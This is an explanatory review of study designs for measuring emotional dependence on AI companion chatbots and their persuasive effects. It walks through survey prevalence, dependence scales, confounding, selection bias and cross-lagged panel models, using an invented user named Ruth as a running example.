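# Study designs for measuring emotional dependence on AI companions and their persuasive effects

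## What the studies try to measure, and what makes a measurement credible

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for this, and some of these have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT is also a companion when somebody talks to it for company.

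Researchers have studied whether users become emotionally dependent on AI companions and how much the chatbots change what users think and do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies link heavy use with loneliness and dependence, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. Some of this disagreement is probably real, but much of it arises because researchers measured different things, or compared the chatbot with different alternatives, and then described their results in the same words.

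### How many people do this

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before a trial in spring 2025. In the past year, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among people who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used products designed for companionship, so dedicated companion apps had reached less than 2% of the whole sample. The base for those two percentages is given in a figure caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the same survey.

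In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) got a very different number. In December 2025, 20.2% of the 2,002 UK adults they surveyed said they had used an AI companion at least once. Their question covered a lifetime instead of a year and included anyone who had ever tried a character-based platform. Kirk and colleagues counted products only among people who had said they went to AI for company or support. Someone who once role-played on Character.AI for fun would count in Enock and Margetts's survey but probably not in Kirk and colleagues'.

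Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, which probably raises their figures. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, put the UK figure at 58%. American figures are lower. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 10% used AI for emotional support, and Pew's table of uses puts companionship at 4%. One in three is therefore better read as the response to a broad question among people who use AI more than most than as the share of people with an AI friend.

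### Heavy use, attachment, dependence, problematic use and loneliness

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the outcomes. Ruth moves to a new city for work, knows nobody there, and installs a companion app in January.

Talking to an AI companion for two hours every night is heavy use, but it does not by itself establish emotional dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, warn that heavy use of conversational AI may stay purposeful and controlled. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, make a similar point using video games, where intensely involved players have shown better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who play casually.

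*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) takes four markers of an attachment bond from the psychology of human relationships: people want to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated from it, go to it for comfort when upset, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. Someone could show all four and be better off, since the fourth is by definition a benefit.

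A user is emotionally dependent on an AI companion when they feel they need it to cope and are distressed when they can't reach it. Separation distress (sadness or unease when contact with the chatbot ends) is also a sign of attachment, so a study has to ask about need as well as sadness to tell the two apart. People can also become more attached without becoming more dependent. Suh and colleagues followed up a five-week trial from 2024 in which participants assigned to talk to a chatbot grew more attached but reported no more dependence. Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting it. If a user opens the app every evening although the conversations have begun to bore them, they still want the experience but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence.

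Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that harms other parts of their life. Suppose Ruth means to stop using a companion app at eleven at night, but continues until two and is late for work. She might do this because the app is amusing, without any emotional need for it. Or she could depend emotionally on twenty minutes with the app each evening without any harm to her work, sleep or friendships.

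Loneliness is different again because it concerns Ruth's life rather than her relation to the app. The WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* defines it as the painful feeling caused by a gap between the social connections people want and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of contact. Ruth could feel less lonely in March than in January while seeing fewer people, which is why Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and socialising separately.

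How much can hang on these distinctions? Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%. Anyone who reported the larger number as the rate of harm would overstate it sixfold. (The smaller one has its own problem: it covers only harm that shows up in the chat, and Ruth may never tell her app that she has stopped calling her sister.)

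### Opinions, choices and actions

A persuasion effect is the change in a belief, choice or action that talking to the chatbot causes, compared with a stated alternative. Suppose Ruth asks her app whether to leave her job. If she then tells a researcher that resigning now seems more sensible, she is stating an attitude. If the researcher offers her a free session with a careers adviser and she accepts, she is making a choice with real consequences, but within the study. If she resigns in April, she is taking an action outside the study.

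Attitudes are by far the easiest outcome to measure, but they may be a poor guide to the others. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions, and recorded both the participants' opinions and whether they signed. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in one study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in another. With so few data points, a moderate correlation is still possible, but researchers should not assume that a shift in opinion carries over into behaviour.

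Researchers usually rely on participants' own reports of what they did in their lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Such reports don't show whether people would have done the same thing without the advice.

### Compared with what?

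"Going to do the same thing anyway" is the heart of the causal question. The effect of the app on Ruth is the difference between two states of the world that are identical up to January:

effect = Ruth's loneliness in March with the app − Ruth's loneliness in March without it

Only one of these ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on Ruth herself. Researchers instead estimate an average effect by comparing comparable groups of people.

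A claim about an app's effect also has to specify what the person would have done without it, because different alternatives can give different correct answers. Suppose Ruth would score 2.6 in March with the app, on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. If she would have scored 2.9 after spending those evenings doing nothing, the app lowers her loneliness by 0.3. Compared with keeping a diary (2.7), it lowers her loneliness by 0.1. Compared with texting a stranger (2.6), it makes no difference, and compared with singing in a choir (2.3), it raises her loneliness by 0.3.

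Published results vary in a similar way. In the experiments De Freitas reviews, some of them his own, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

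Other comparisons answer narrower questions. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot with colder versions of the same model. That isolates the effect of warmth, but by itself it can't show whether Ruth should have a chatbot at all. A comparison with usual life comes closer to what a regulator would want to know, but usual life changes over time and can include AI. In the 2024 trial that Suh and colleagues followed up, the comparison group went on using the internet and AI as they normally would. Fang and colleagues gave every participant ChatGPT, so they caution that holidays or the season could explain a change that the whole sample shared.

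### How a harmless app can look harmful

The simplest design compares people who use companions with people who don't. Here is an invented population of 1,000 people in which the app has no effect on anyone, but lonely people install it more often.

| Before the app existed | People | Install it | Later loneliness, users | Later loneliness, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200 | 120 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
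| Not lonely | 800 | 80 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Within each row, users and non-users score the same. When the rows are combined, users average half a point lonelier because 60% of them were lonely to begin with, compared with 10% of non-users. This distortion can even hide a benefit. If the app lowered every user's loneliness by 0.2, users would average 2.4, still higher than the non-users' average of 2.1.

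The cause is self-selection. People choose whether to use a chatbot, so users already differ from non-users before they start. Earlier loneliness is a confounder, meaning something that influences both use and the outcome and so creates a link between them that is not causal. Ruth's move is another confounder, since it left her without her friends and with empty evenings. If a researcher surveys people only once, in March, the same problem appears as reverse causation, where loneliness is the supposed effect of use but is really its cause. Fang and colleagues note that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use, so causation can run both ways at once.

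Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users would correct the comparison in the table. With real people, this works only if researchers measured loneliness and every other important confounder beforehand, and nobody has a complete list of those confounders. A randomized trial doesn't require one. If researchers randomly assign the app to 500 of the 1,000 people, each half will contain about 100 lonely people and average about 2.2, so the estimated effect will be near zero, which is correct in this example.

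Self-selection affects both who joins a study and how they experience the chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. Studies of volunteers would therefore overstate how well chatbots comfort people in general. Randomized trials average over many people who would never have installed the app, so the effect on someone like Ruth, who went looking for it, could be quite different.

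### What can still go wrong in a trial

A trial participant who is asked every Friday how sad she is that the week's chats are over will soon guess what the researchers are interested in, and she may give the answers she thinks they want. This is called a demand effect. Much of it cancels out in the comparison if both groups answer the same questions, but the risk of bias is greater when one group can tell that it got the chatbot of interest. Kirk and colleagues added a check that relied less on what people say. At the end, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once, and since the pay was fixed, saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. The researchers note that some participants may just have been polite.

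Ecological validity is how closely the people, chatbot and setting of a study match real use. Ruth picked her app, gave it a name and talks to it at midnight when she can't sleep. By contrast, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) used short first encounters with a companion that participants could not customise. The researchers accepted this limitation in return for control. Persuasion studies differ from real use mostly in how much attention people pay. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to stay in the conversation, which they might have left outside a study.

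Attrition, when participants drop out of a study, matters little unless the chatbot is the reason they leave. If a dull chatbot drives away busy and sociable people while a charming one keeps them, the remaining groups will differ, and this differential attrition can undo the balance created by random assignment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who began the conversations reached the final session, with no difference between conditions, which is good retention for a four-week trial. Surveys without random assignment have a similar problem. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study with two waves of questions, the researchers examined who came back and applied a statistical correction for those who didn't, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from factors they never observed.

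Random assignment also rules out self-selection only when researchers compare the assigned groups. If people in Ruth's group chat for anywhere from one to thirty minutes a day, how long Ruth chats depends on her own choices and perhaps partly on the chatbot. Minutes of use are a post-treatment variable, meaning one measured after assignment that the assignment may have changed. Comparing heavy with light users within a trial therefore reintroduces self-selection.

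Finally, studies use different scales, so researchers often standardize the size of an effect by dividing the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result is written d when it compares two groups. In the sample of Fang and colleagues, loneliness averaged 2.22 on the 1-to-4 scale with an SD of 0.77, so an app that lowered it by 0.2 points would have an effect of 0.26 SD. Among people whose loneliness varied less, with an SD of 0.4, the same 0.2-point drop would be an effect of 0.5 SD, although they would feel no more relief.

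## Questionnaires and one-time surveys

The obvious way to find out whether someone depends emotionally on a companion app is to ask them. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and can reach thousands of people, which is probably why so much of the research on emotional dependence relies on one. But the questions have to measure dependence rather than, say, fondness for the app. And if lonelier people score higher, that could reflect how they answer questionnaires rather than a real link between loneliness and dependence.

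### How researchers build a dependence scale

Researchers write many narrow statements about dependence, ask people how much they agree with each, and add up or average the ratings. A single question such as "Are you dependent on your chatbot?" would leave each respondent to decide what dependence means.

For *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 64 Chinese college students to rate their dependence on conversational AI from 1 to 9, then interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They used the interviews and existing questionnaires about smartphones, social media, gaming and short videos to write 51 statements on eight themes, including withdrawal, relapse, virtual intimacy and "cognitive outsourcing" (letting the AI do one's thinking).

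They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the answers of 547 students. This technique finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, on the assumption that each group has a common cause, called a factor. A statement's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. The researchers dropped statements that loaded weakly or loaded on several factors, which left 20 statements in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. They tested this grouping on 687 other students with a confirmatory factor analysis, and it fitted those students' answers reasonably well.

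Factor analysis can only sort the statements that researchers put in. Here the interview guide drew on addiction theory and the interviewees already considered themselves dependent, so addiction-like symptoms were likely to come up. Chen, Wang and colleagues had criticised older scales for missing features particular to chatbots, such as cognitive outsourcing, but after they pruned their own statements, neither cognitive outsourcing nor virtual intimacy remained a separate group. The loss of virtual intimacy matters more for research on companions.

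### Why a high alpha proves little

Most papers then report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the statements. If there are k statements with equal variance, and any two of them correlate at r on average, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If statements have an average correlation of 0.3, four of them give an alpha of 0.63 and twenty give 0.90, so a researcher can raise alpha just by making the questionnaire longer. Asking nearly the same thing several times also raises it. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.946 for five statements, and *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.948 for another five. These alphas imply an average correlation of about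 0.78 between the statements in each set, so the fifth statement added very little new information.

A high alpha does not show that a scale measures dependence. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth and other users whether they like their app, enjoy it, look forward to it, find it pleasant and would recommend it. Alpha would probably be excellent, but the scale would measure fondness, even if it were titled "AI Dependence Scale".

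To show that a scale is valid, researchers have to compare it with something outside it, as they have done with depression screening. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) used a two-question depression screen with a suggested cut-off of 3 out of 6. At that score, the screen catches about 83% of people with major depression and correctly clears about 92% of people without it. Researchers could calculate those percentages only after establishing by some other means who was depressed.

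The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence does not establish dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder, so researchers have no diagnosis on which to base a cut-off score. Barrios and colleagues therefore treat the 8-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which they translated into Spanish, as a continuous score with no clinical threshold.

Researchers have mostly checked these questionnaires against other questionnaires. Scores on the 20-item scale correlated at 0.51 with a social media addiction scale, and at 0.30 with how long students said they used AI. Yang and colleagues compared their five statements with a short-video addiction scale, and Barrios and colleagues compared theirs with screens for anxiety and depression. None of these teams used a clinician's interview or a usage log, so a high score doesn't establish whether a student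 would struggle to go a week without the chatbot.

### Where the statements come from

Scales with similar names can have very different ancestors.

| Instrument | Source of the statements | What a high scorer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale, 20 items | Student interviews and technology addiction scales | Poor control, distress when cut off, better mood from use, conflict with the rest of life |
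| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, 8 items | Written for chatbots in general | Excessive trust in answers, compulsive consultation, trouble functioning without access |
| Problematic Conversational AI Use Scale | A social media addiction scale | Six symptoms of addiction, including tolerance, withdrawal and relapse |
| Compulsive Social Chatbot Conversation Scale | Research on compulsive smartphone use | Compulsive chatting |
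| Five items used by Yang and colleagues | The craving part of a scale of dependence in close relationships | Emotional reliance on AI |
| Five items used by Zhao and colleagues | A scale of dependence on other people and a scale of rapport with robots | Reliance, need and a felt connection |

Scales borrowed from smartphone and social media research are based on the idea that the problem is being unable to put a device down. One item in the social media scale is about spending a lot of time thinking about social media or planning to use it. If a researcher replaces "social media" with "my AI companion", a person who is happily infatuated will agree, as they might about a new boyfriend. Scales borrowed from research on human relationships measure need and longing, which are closer to emotional dependence, but they can miss whether the habit is harmful. Yang and colleagues accept this and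 state that their measure does not assess addiction or problematic use.

A scale's results may also depend on which older questionnaires it was adapted from. The 20-item scale, built largely from addiction questionnaires, correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction. Yang and colleagues' statements, which came from a relationship scale, correlated at only 0.22 with short-video addiction. This comparison is suggestive at best because the samples and comparison scales differed, but the pattern is consistent with addiction questionnaires correlating partly because they share wording.

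A more basic confusion is between needing a chatbot emotionally and needing it to get work done. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI dependence" for students who can't complete academic tasks without AI. Barrios and colleagues' definition combines academic support, social interaction and emotional reassurance. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT and someone like Ruth, who can't get to sleep without talking to her app, could end up with the same score. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns about mixing emotional and functional dependence, and adds that some scales built around strong emotional attachment contain no indicators of dependence.

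### Addiction, attachment, or neither

Researchers also disagree about whether there is a distinct condition to measure. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that there is too little evidence of people suffering negative consequences or becoming less able to function.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, reached a similar conclusion (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The team examined 12 original studies of robots, scripted chatbots and apps based on large language models, using strict definitions. A bond counted as attachment only if it served all four functions described earlier, including that of a secure base, and use counted as problematic only if it involved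 more than relying on a chatbot for reassurance.

Judged this way, the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results are evidence of support, but they do not show whether the students used Replika as a secure base or would have been upset to lose it.

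The review's verdict is about missing evidence, and its own evidence base is thin. It covers only twelve studies across several technologies, and two of them were preprints. The team had lost the detailed logs of its original database search, so it verified each included study, and it describes the final set as non-exhaustive. The review gives good reasons for not calling users addicts, but much weaker reasons for thinking that no users are addicted.

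De Freitas reads the evidence on attachment differently and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". In one study described in Harvard's summary of his work, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. This result is consistent with the view of Impram and Szabo's team, because they treat feeling close as only part of attachment. Some of the dispute is about definitions. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes a study that defined generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems combined with difficulty stopping. Researchers who use that definition can't test whether attachment leads to addiction, because the definition already makes attachment part of addiction.

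Researchers still have good reason to measure dependence. Loneliness isn't a disorder either, and they learn a lot by measuring it. If they waited for an agreed diagnosis, they would have no data for deciding whether one made sense, and people in difficulty would go uncounted in the meantime. Some people do seem to be in difficulty. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) announced research by the doctoral student Karen Shen and colleagues on users whose addictive patterns affect their daily lives.

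*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* makes a sensible compromise by dropping the word "pathological" from the name of its outcome and ruling out reading the score as a diagnosis, a clinical threshold or an estimate of prevalence. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a concept called attachment dysregulation, meaning difficulty adapting when a particular AI relationship is disrupted. It sets a harder test, which is whether this concept predicts lasting distress or interference with daily life beyond what general dependence on AI predicts. Every dependence scale should have to pass a similar test, because a 20-statement scale adds little if hours of use and a single question about fondness predict who gets into trouble just as well.

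### When two questionnaires share more than their subject

A dependence scale and a loneliness scale in the same survey can correlate partly because both include questions about loneliness. For example, if the dependence scale includes the statement "Without my AI companion I would feel alone", lonely respondents will tend to agree with it, which raises their dependence scores.

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, tried to avoid this. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 had used AI in the past three months for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings and experiences. The loneliness scale covered lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. The researchers wrote four dependence statements that mention none of these. One reads "I find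 it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". The others are about relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it is unavailable, and struggling to manage one's emotions without it. The four statements had an alpha of 0.852, but the researchers say they do not treat this as proof of validity.

Companion users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. But among users, each additional point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, after adjusting for frequency of use, human contacts and personal circumstances. This difference would not have been visible if use and dependence had been measured as the same thing.

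The careful wording removes the most obvious overlap between the two scales, but probably not all of it. People who find their emotions hard to manage in general will tend to agree that they find them hard to manage without AI, and they may well be lonelier. General distress can then make scores on the two scales correlate even though the scales share no words.

Answering style is another possible connection. Some people agree with most statements put to them. All four dependence statements in Guangzhou point the same way, so a habitual agreer gets a high dependence score and perhaps a high loneliness score too. As a rough guide, if style accounts for 10% of the variation in each of two scores, the scores will correlate at about 0.1 even when the traits behind them are unrelated. (Habitual agreement can't easily explain why the Guangzhou users were less lonely than non-users, since it would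 push that result the other way.)

Researchers call this shared-method bias, and their usual checks for it vary in quality. Yang and colleagues, who surveyed 1,589 Chinese adolescents, first used Harman's test. Researchers using this test put every question into a single factor analysis and suspect bias if one factor explains more than about 40% of the variation. The largest factor explained 16%, but this is weak reassurance because questions on four different topics would seldom produce one dominant factor, even if answering style had inflated every correlation a little. In a better check, they added to their statistical model a factor that influenced all answers equally, and it accounted for about 3% of the variation. By the rule of thumb above, this would explain only about 0.03 of the 0.17 correlation between anxiety and dependence on AI, assuming that answering style affects every question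 equally.

Zhao and colleagues found that among 1,622 pupils, dependence on AI correlated at 0.30 with narcissistic traits but at only 0.15 with anxiety. Pupils rated both dependence and narcissism from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whereas for anxiety they reported how often they had symptoms. Dependence may really be more closely related to narcissism than to anxiety, but a tendency to answer agreement scales in a similar way, whatever the question, would produce the same pattern.

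These correlations are also so small that adjusting for other factors can remove them. Barrios and colleagues found slightly higher dependence scores among students who screened positive for anxiety, but the association did not hold after they adjusted for the students' social and academic background.

### Adding chat histories to a survey

Researchers can rely less on questionnaires by examining the conversations themselves. Yutong Zhang of Stanford University and colleagues did this in a study of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 4 August 2026. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they surveyed 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated a total of 4,363 chat sessions.

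*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) examined how people used the chatbot, how intensively they used it, and how much they disclosed about themselves. It identified companionship use from each person's stated main purpose, their description of the relationship, and the content of donated chats. The share of people using the chatbot for companionship was 11.8% by their own account and 92.9% by the chat logs, though the second figure covers only people who donated chats.

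In the preprint, people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to the chatbots for companionship, and this use was associated with lower well-being. The finding that attracted most attention was that the users who opened up most to their chatbots had the lowest well-being, and this link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to (SmarterArticles, *Social Junk Food*, 2026). Many readers would find this surprising because confiding usually brings people closer together. Zhang compared AI companionship to a social snack or even junk food because it gives short-term relief but lacks what long-term emotional health requires.

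A one-time survey can't support that comparison. Unhappy people may confide more, which is the reverse causation described earlier, and confiding may even have helped them somewhat. The donated chats provide a better record of what people confided, but they don't solve this problem because nobody measured how those people felt before the chats began.

The role of small social networks can also be explained without assuming that disclosure to a chatbot does harm. People with several close friends can talk about a bad month with their friends, the chatbot or both, so what they tell the chatbot is a poor guide to how they are doing. People with nobody else to tell will take every crisis to the app, so disclosure would track unhappiness most closely among them. It's also possible that disclosure does harm isolated people most, and these data can't distinguish the two explanations. A 12-month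 follow-up of Character.AI users is better suited to showing whether disclosure or unhappiness came first.

In Guangzhou, Chen, Yang and Chang found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than people who didn't, and that the gap was largest among people with few human contacts (1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connectedness, against 0.7 at the upper quartile). Zhang's result on disclosure doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it compares users with one another. When the Guangzhou researchers compared users with one another, the more dependent ones were lonelier, which fits Zhang's findings quite well. The populations also had little in common, and neither team could say how lonely or unhappy anyone had been before they started using AI.

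### Recruiting from fan forums

Users of dedicated companion apps are hard to find. Even the large UK survey by Kirk and colleagues included fewer than 40 of them, so researchers often recruit where these users gather. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users recruited from social media groups about companion chatbots. Those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

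People who join a group about their chatbot are likely to care about it more than most users do. People who got bored have left, and so have many of those who felt the app was bad for them. A sample from such a group therefore can't show how common dependence is. A researcher who recruited from a support group for people trying to quit would instead get too many people who feel the app is bad for them.

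Recruiting from a forum can also distort correlations. In an invented population of 1,000 users, half are lonely and half are attached to their chatbot, with no relationship between the two, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. Suppose 40% of users who are lonely, attached or both join the forum, because they want company or want to talk about their companion, but only 4% of those who are neither join.

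| | Lonely members | Members who are not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Not attached | 100 | 10 | 91% |

Attachment appears to protect forum members strongly against loneliness, even though it makes no difference to loneliness in the population. This happens because the members who aren't attached mostly joined because they were lonely. If people joined for different reasons, the distortion could go the other way, and a researcher who sees only the forum can't tell which has happened.

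Recruiting more people from forums would reduce random error but not the bias that comes from recruiting there. Researchers can ask the same questions of people recruited in several ways and see whether the results agree. Drawing a random sample from all of an app's accounts would be better still, even though some people would decline to take part, but only the company has the full list of accounts.

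## Surveys that follow the same people for months

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people several times, and they call each round of questions a wave. If they survey a user in January, May and September instead of only in March, they can see whether she began using the companion app more before or after she became lonelier. They can also compare her answers in September with her own answers in May instead of with another person's.

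Knowing the order of events rules out some explanations, since loneliness in September can't have caused chatting in May. But it doesn't prove that the earlier event caused the later one, because people also act on what they expect to happen. If Ruth had installed the app in December because she was dreading the move, her use would have come before her loneliness without causing any of it.

### The cross-lagged model

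To find out whether use leads to loneliness, loneliness leads to use, or both, researchers usually fit a cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, describes a review of 270 journal articles in which more than 90% of the models for two-way questions like this were of that type. If L(t) is a person's loneliness at wave t and U(t) is their chatbot use, the model is

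L(t) = α₁ + β₁ L(t−1) + γ₁ U(t−1) + error

U(t) = α₂ + β₂ U(t−1) + γ₂ L(t−1) + error

The α terms are constants, and the β terms measure how strongly each variable's value at one wave predicts its value at the next. The γ terms are the cross-lagged coefficients. Suppose two people were equally lonely at the last wave, but one used the chatbot one unit more. γ₁ is the predicted difference in their loneliness now, and γ₂ is the equivalent for the effect of loneliness on use.

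The cross-lagged panel model compares people with each other, and Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that its coefficients can mislead when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose Ruth and Tom both score 2.6 for loneliness in May, but Tom is usually lonelier than that and Ruth is usually less lonely. By September each will probably have drifted back towards their usual level, leaving Tom lonelier than Ruth. If people who are usually lonely also tend to use chatbots more, Tom's heavier use in May will appear to have caused the difference.

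This artefact can be large. In an invented population, neither use nor loneliness has any effect on the other. Half of the variation in use comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from ups and downs that are gone by the next wave. The lasting parts of use and loneliness correlate at 0.6. The basic model then gives these standardized coefficients:

| Lasting share of the variation in loneliness scores | Use → later loneliness (γ₁) | Loneliness → later use (γ₂) |
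|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The two rows differ only in how stable the loneliness measure is, but they would lead a researcher to different conclusions. From the first, the researcher would conclude that lonely people turn to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier, and from the second, that loneliness drives use far more than use drives loneliness. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports a similar problem in simulated data, where under realistic assumptions the basic model is very likely to produce effects that don't exist and sometimes underestimates real ones.

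Hamaker and her co-authors proposed adding a random intercept for each variable, which represents a person's usual level. The new model first splits every score into three parts:

L(t) = μ(t) + I + l(t)

Here μ(t) is the average for everyone at wave t, I is the person's lasting difference from that average, and l(t) is their deviation from their own usual level at that wave. If the average is 2.2 and Ruth is usually 0.3 above it, a score of 2.9 means she is 0.4 lonelier than usual. Use splits in the same way, with u(t) as the deviation, and the cross-lagged equations then link only the deviations:

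l(t) = β₁ l(t−1) + γ₁ u(t−1) + error

u(t) = β₂ u(t−1) + γ₂ l(t−1) + error

Now γ₁ shows whether Ruth is lonelier than usual after a period in which she chatted more than usual. In the invented population, both cross-lagged coefficients would be zero. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this approach adjusts for every stable difference between people that has a constant influence, including unmeasured ones. It requires at least three waves.

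A random intercept can also remove part of the effect being studied. If Ruth had been using a companion app for three years before the first wave, and it had slowly made her lonelier, the model would treat the added loneliness as part of her usual level. The gap between waves also matters. *The within-between dispute in cross-lagged panel research* urges researchers to think harder about the timescale on which a process operates. If a conversation comforts someone for an evening and a neglected friendship takes two years to fade, surveys four months apart could miss both effects.

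### Does use predict later loneliness?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study had 2,149 participants and four survey waves, four months apart. Half of the participants lived in the UK, and the rest lived in the US, Canada and Australia. In any given wave, roughly 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship, so the category is broader than having an AI companion.

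The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and increased use predicted more isolation at the next wave. Feeling less connected also predicted more use later, but use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

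Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), is that feelings of isolation shift fairly easily, whereas a sense of being socially connected is closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot habit is unlikely to change. This is plausible, but the pattern also resembles the one in the invented table. There, a changeable measure of loneliness produced links in both directions and a stable one produced a link mostly from loneliness to use, although chatbots had no effect. Four waves are enough for a random-intercept model, which removes this artefact, and the result for isolation deserves much weight only if it holds up in such a model. Readers can't tell from the wording of a result which model was used, because researchers describe coefficients from models with and without random intercepts as the effect of an "increase" in use.

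One significant result and one non-significant result don't show that chatbot use affects isolation and connection differently, since the two estimates could be quite close. Folk and Dunn also warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. The link from loneliness to later chatbot use appeared with both measures, so for now it is better supported than the claim that chatbots make people lonelier, which rests on a single question.

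### Tracing an effect through intermediate steps

Yutong Zhang and colleagues, who ran the one-time survey of Character.AI users, also conducted a panel study. In *Living with AI Companions*, they report surveying 1,182 US users and reaching 439 of them again about 12 months later. They tested two accounts of how companions might lower well-being. In one, early heavy use becomes lasting heavy use, which makes people less happy. In the other, heavy use crowds out time with other people. Researchers call the intermediate step a mediator, and they estimate its role by multiplying coefficients. For the first account, leaving out the adjustments for age, gender and so on, the equations are

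later use = a × earlier use + error

later well-being = b × later use + c × earlier use + r × earlier well-being + error

The indirect link from earlier use to later well-being is a × b, and the direct link is c. For intensity of use, a was 0.42 and b was −0.08, so the indirect link was about −0.03. The direct link was also about −0.03, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.06, so there may be no direct link. The indirect link was −0.02 for self-disclosure. For companionship use, it was also −0.02 when companionship was judged from people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots, but −0.01 and not statistically significant when it was measured by their stated main purpose.

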